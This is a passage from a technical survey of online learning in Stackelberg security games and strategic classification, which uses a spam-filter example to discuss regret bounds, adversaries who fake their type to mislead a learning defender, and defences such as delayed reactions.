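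The defender in this model already knows the payoffs of every type on the list and is unsure only which type will attack. Balcan and colleagues prove that if the number of types is unlimited, regret can grow in proportion to T, so the defender may never improve.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows for attackers whose strength changes, such as a botnet owner who takes over more computers and can hit more servers at once. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits can vary between rounds. The defender sees only the combined result of each round, yet its regret grows no faster than √T, and no algorithm can guarantee slower growth in this model. The defender again knows every type's payoffs, so it is learning to cope with changes in who attacks and how heavily, rather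 than learning what the attacks cost.

### Learning a classifier from altered data

A classifier's weights vary continuously, and so do the adversary's changes to its data, so there is no finite set of regions for the learner to map. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2018) instead have the learner adjust its classifier step by step to reduce its loss. In each round it deploys a linear classifier, and one person responds by altering their features. The learner sees the altered features and afterwards the true label, but not the original features or the person's costs.

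With a single weight w, the method works like this. The learner deploys either w + δ or w - δ, each with probability one half. It takes the loss it observes, divided by δ, as its estimate of the slope, with a minus sign if it deployed w - δ. On average the estimate is

[L(w + δ) - L(w - δ)] / 2δ

where L(w) is the loss after people have responded to w. The estimate therefore includes the effect of their reactions, although the learner has no model of them. It lowers w if the estimate is positive and raises it if the estimate is negative.

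Moving downhill on the loss is guaranteed to lead to the best classifier only if the loss is convex. In the spam game with linear loss, the sender lowers a message's score by ‖w‖²/ρ, where ρ sets the cost of changing the message. The learner's hinge loss on spam is then max(0, 1 - w·x + ‖w‖²/ρ), which is convex in w for every ρ. If the sender of a legitimate message also lowers its score, the loss on that message is not convex, like the loss on good applicants in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model. Dong and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that only people with bad labels manipulate. The learner therefore doesn't need to know anyone's costs, but it does need to know that they belong to a family that makes its loss convex.

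The learner may also be unsure which manipulations are possible. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulations* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies people who can each move their features up to some distance, which varies from person to person and is unknown to the learner. If the learner sees each person's original features before choosing a classifier, its number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. When the set of possible manipulations has a less regular shape, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, even if the learner sees both the original and the manipulated features. With a thousand candidates, and ignoring constant factors, the learner would make about ten mistakes in the first case and could make about a thousand in the second.

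Lechner, Urner and Ben-David's method, which uses unlabelled data from earlier rounds, has weaker requirements. People do not have to respond optimally, as long as every change they made was feasible for them. But the data may not include manipulations that no earlier classifier rewarded.

### A sender that knows the provider is learning

Most of these methods treat a response as honest evidence about the follower. Letchford and colleagues assume that the follower considers only the current round, or that a new follower arrives each time, so no follower has a reason to mislead the leader. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) partly relaxes this assumption by modelling a follower that randomises its behaviour to hide its intentions but is unaware that the leader has chosen its moves to reveal them.

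If the sender in the small game knows that the provider is testing for the sender's switching point and will then commit permanently, it can behave like a different type of sender during the tests. The table shows the resulting outcomes for the provider, with commitments just short of the switching point rounded.

| Type that the sender imitates | Strict share the provider settles on | Provider's payoff | Sender's true payoff |
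|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest responses) | 50% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain writing under the tolerant filter is worth only 1/9 | 10% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Plain writing is never worthwhile | 100% | 2 | 1 |

The second row describes a sender that would write plainly only if at least 90 per cent of messages faced the tolerant filter. If the real sender imitates it, the provider runs the tolerant filter that often to get plain messages. Over ten rounds of testing by halving, the real sender gets about 0.67 less than it would by responding honestly. It then gets 0.4 more in every later round, so it makes up the loss within two of those rounds.

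The sender does even better in the third row. The provider concludes that nothing will make the sender write plainly, so it runs the strict filter, and the sender earns 1 by using disguise against it. The sender loses about 5 by keeping up this pretence during the tests, which include a final check of the tolerant filter alone, and it needs about ten more rounds to make up the loss. The provider ends up with 2, which it could have had without testing.

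Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found that this last outcome is normal in security games. An attacker who deceives the defender optimally usually leads her to her maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff. She could have computed that strategy from her own payoffs alone, so learning about the attacker was useless. In that paper, the attacker could imitate only types from a given list. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, removed this restriction and showed that a follower can always compute optimal or near-optimal payoffs to fake. To do so, the follower has to know how the leader will use what she learns.

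Gan and colleagues also propose a defence: the defender announces in advance how she will treat each type she might appear to discover. Suppose nine senders in ten have the original payoffs and one in ten really is of the type in the table's second row. If the provider believes what it sees, they all behave like the second type and it gets 3.1 from each. If it announces that everyone will face the strict filter just under half the time, whatever they do in the tests, the nine gain nothing from pretending, so they write plainly while the tenth uses disguise. The provider then averages about 3.3, so in this example it does better by promising to ignore part of what it learns.

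### Waiting before reacting

Deception pays because a false response today brings a better filter tomorrow. Haghtalab and colleagues weaken this link by making the learner react slowly. Their followers discount the future, which means that a payoff in the next round is worth only a fraction γ of the same payoff now. (This γ has nothing to do with the price of manipulation.)

Suppose the provider keeps each test filter in place for 50 rounds and uses only the sender's first response to it. A false first response cannot affect the filter until 50 rounds later. Since the sender's payoffs in the small game lie between 0 and 1, the most it can gain is

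γ⁵⁰ + γ⁵¹ + γ⁵² + ... = γ⁵⁰/(1 - γ)

which is about 0.05 when γ is 0.9. The sender will therefore lie only if the lie costs it no more than 0.05 in the current round. This is true only when the strict share is within about 0.026 of its real switching point, where it hardly cares which tactic it uses. The provider can still locate that point well enough to earn about 3.47. If it had reacted at once, a sender with the same γ would have gained by imitating the type in the table's second row.

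Haghtalab and colleagues generalize this approach. Delay makes a far-sighted follower's responses nearly optimal for the current round, so the learner needs a method that tolerates small errors in those responses. They show such methods exist for security games, finite Stackelberg games in general, and strategic classification, where the downhill search still works when the losses it observes contain small errors.

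Because the provider waits after each test, ten tests take 500 rounds instead of ten. The wait must be longer if the adversary is more patient. If γ is 0.99, the provider has to wait about 750 rounds after each test for the same protection, and if the adversary doesn't discount the future at all, no delay is long enough.

Real spammers are probably not this patient. Brückner argued that they will not sacrifice a campaign to learn about the filter, and if so, they are unlikely to sacrifice one to mislead it. There are also many spammers, so a small sender that disguises its messages to fool the provider bears the whole cost while every other sender shares the benefit. Deception is a more serious worry with a single persistent opponent, such as a state-backed group that attacks the same network for years.

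### When the adversary is learning too

An adversary that adapts slowly can also disrupt these methods, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The follower in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) learns from experience and responds to the average of everything the leader has done so far. If such a sender has seen the tolerant filter for 1,000 rounds, it keeps writing plainly until it has seen the strict filter for about 1,000 more. The provider therefore can't test two very different commitments in quick succession. According to the paper, earlier work proved that finding the best commitment against such a follower can take a number of rounds exponential in the size of the game.

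They settle for a local Stackelberg equilibrium, a commitment that the leader cannot improve much with small changes. Their algorithm changes the average a little at a time, and the number of rounds it needs is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in the accuracy required. A local optimum can be much worse than the global one. In the small game, a provider that starts with the strict filter and makes only small changes stays there, because if it ran the filter slightly less often, the sender would go on disguising its messages and the provider's payoff would fall below 2. The provider would have to accept these lower payoffs on the way to the payoff of almost 3.5. In security games, however, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a local optimum is as good for the defender as a global one.

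Learning the right costs partway through a game does not always help either. In *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025), a leader plans a whole sequence of moves from its model of the follower, then receives an updated model midway and replans the rest. A leader that starts with the wrong model can end up with a lower total cost than one that had the correct model all along. With plans fixed in advance, this happens because the best plan may accept an early loss in return for the effect of a later commitment. When the leader replans, it has already taken the loss, so it drops the commitment. A leader with a wrong model may never have taken the loss.

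Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues found that this happened fairly often in simulated collision avoidance between moving vehicles or robots. They did not test it on security data. The result gives a learner no reason to prefer wrong costs, because it can't tell in advance which errors will help. But a provider that expects to revise its filter in a month should take that revision into account when it chooses today's filter.

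### What a security team would need

Learning the adversary's costs first requires many rounds of roughly the same game. An email provider gets a new campaign to learn from every few hours, but a bank that suffers three large frauds a year has too few rounds. The costs must also stay the same while the team learns them. If each round lasts a day, the 500 rounds of slow testing take more than 16 months, long enough for attackers to buy new tools. The team's experiments may also change the costs, as American colleges did when they dropped admission tests.

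The team must also see the attacks and link each one to the model the attacker was responding to. The faster of Balcan and colleagues' two guarantees also requires the team to identify the type of attacker. Successful attacks are the hardest to see. If spam that gets through goes unreported, the provider may think a filter has discouraged spammers when it has only failed to catch their messages. Working out the attacker's cost from a single altered message, as in the one-feature game, also requires the original, and Benfield and colleagues doubted that defenders would have the earlier versions of a spam email.

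Finally, the team has to be able to tolerate losses from the experiments, because exploring means running models that it expects to do badly. In the small game, ten tests on an honest sender bring the provider a total of 17.5, compared with 20 from the strict filter. The provider recovers the difference within two rounds once it has found the better commitment. A regret bound limits the total loss over many rounds, but any single round can still be a disaster. Blum and colleagues accept that learning from attacks "may be questionable when the attacker is a terrorist" and consider it perfectly reasonable for routine operations against smugglers. Most spam is like the smuggling case, but a team defending against malware that could shut down a hospital would have to estimate the attacker's costs from something other than live attacks.
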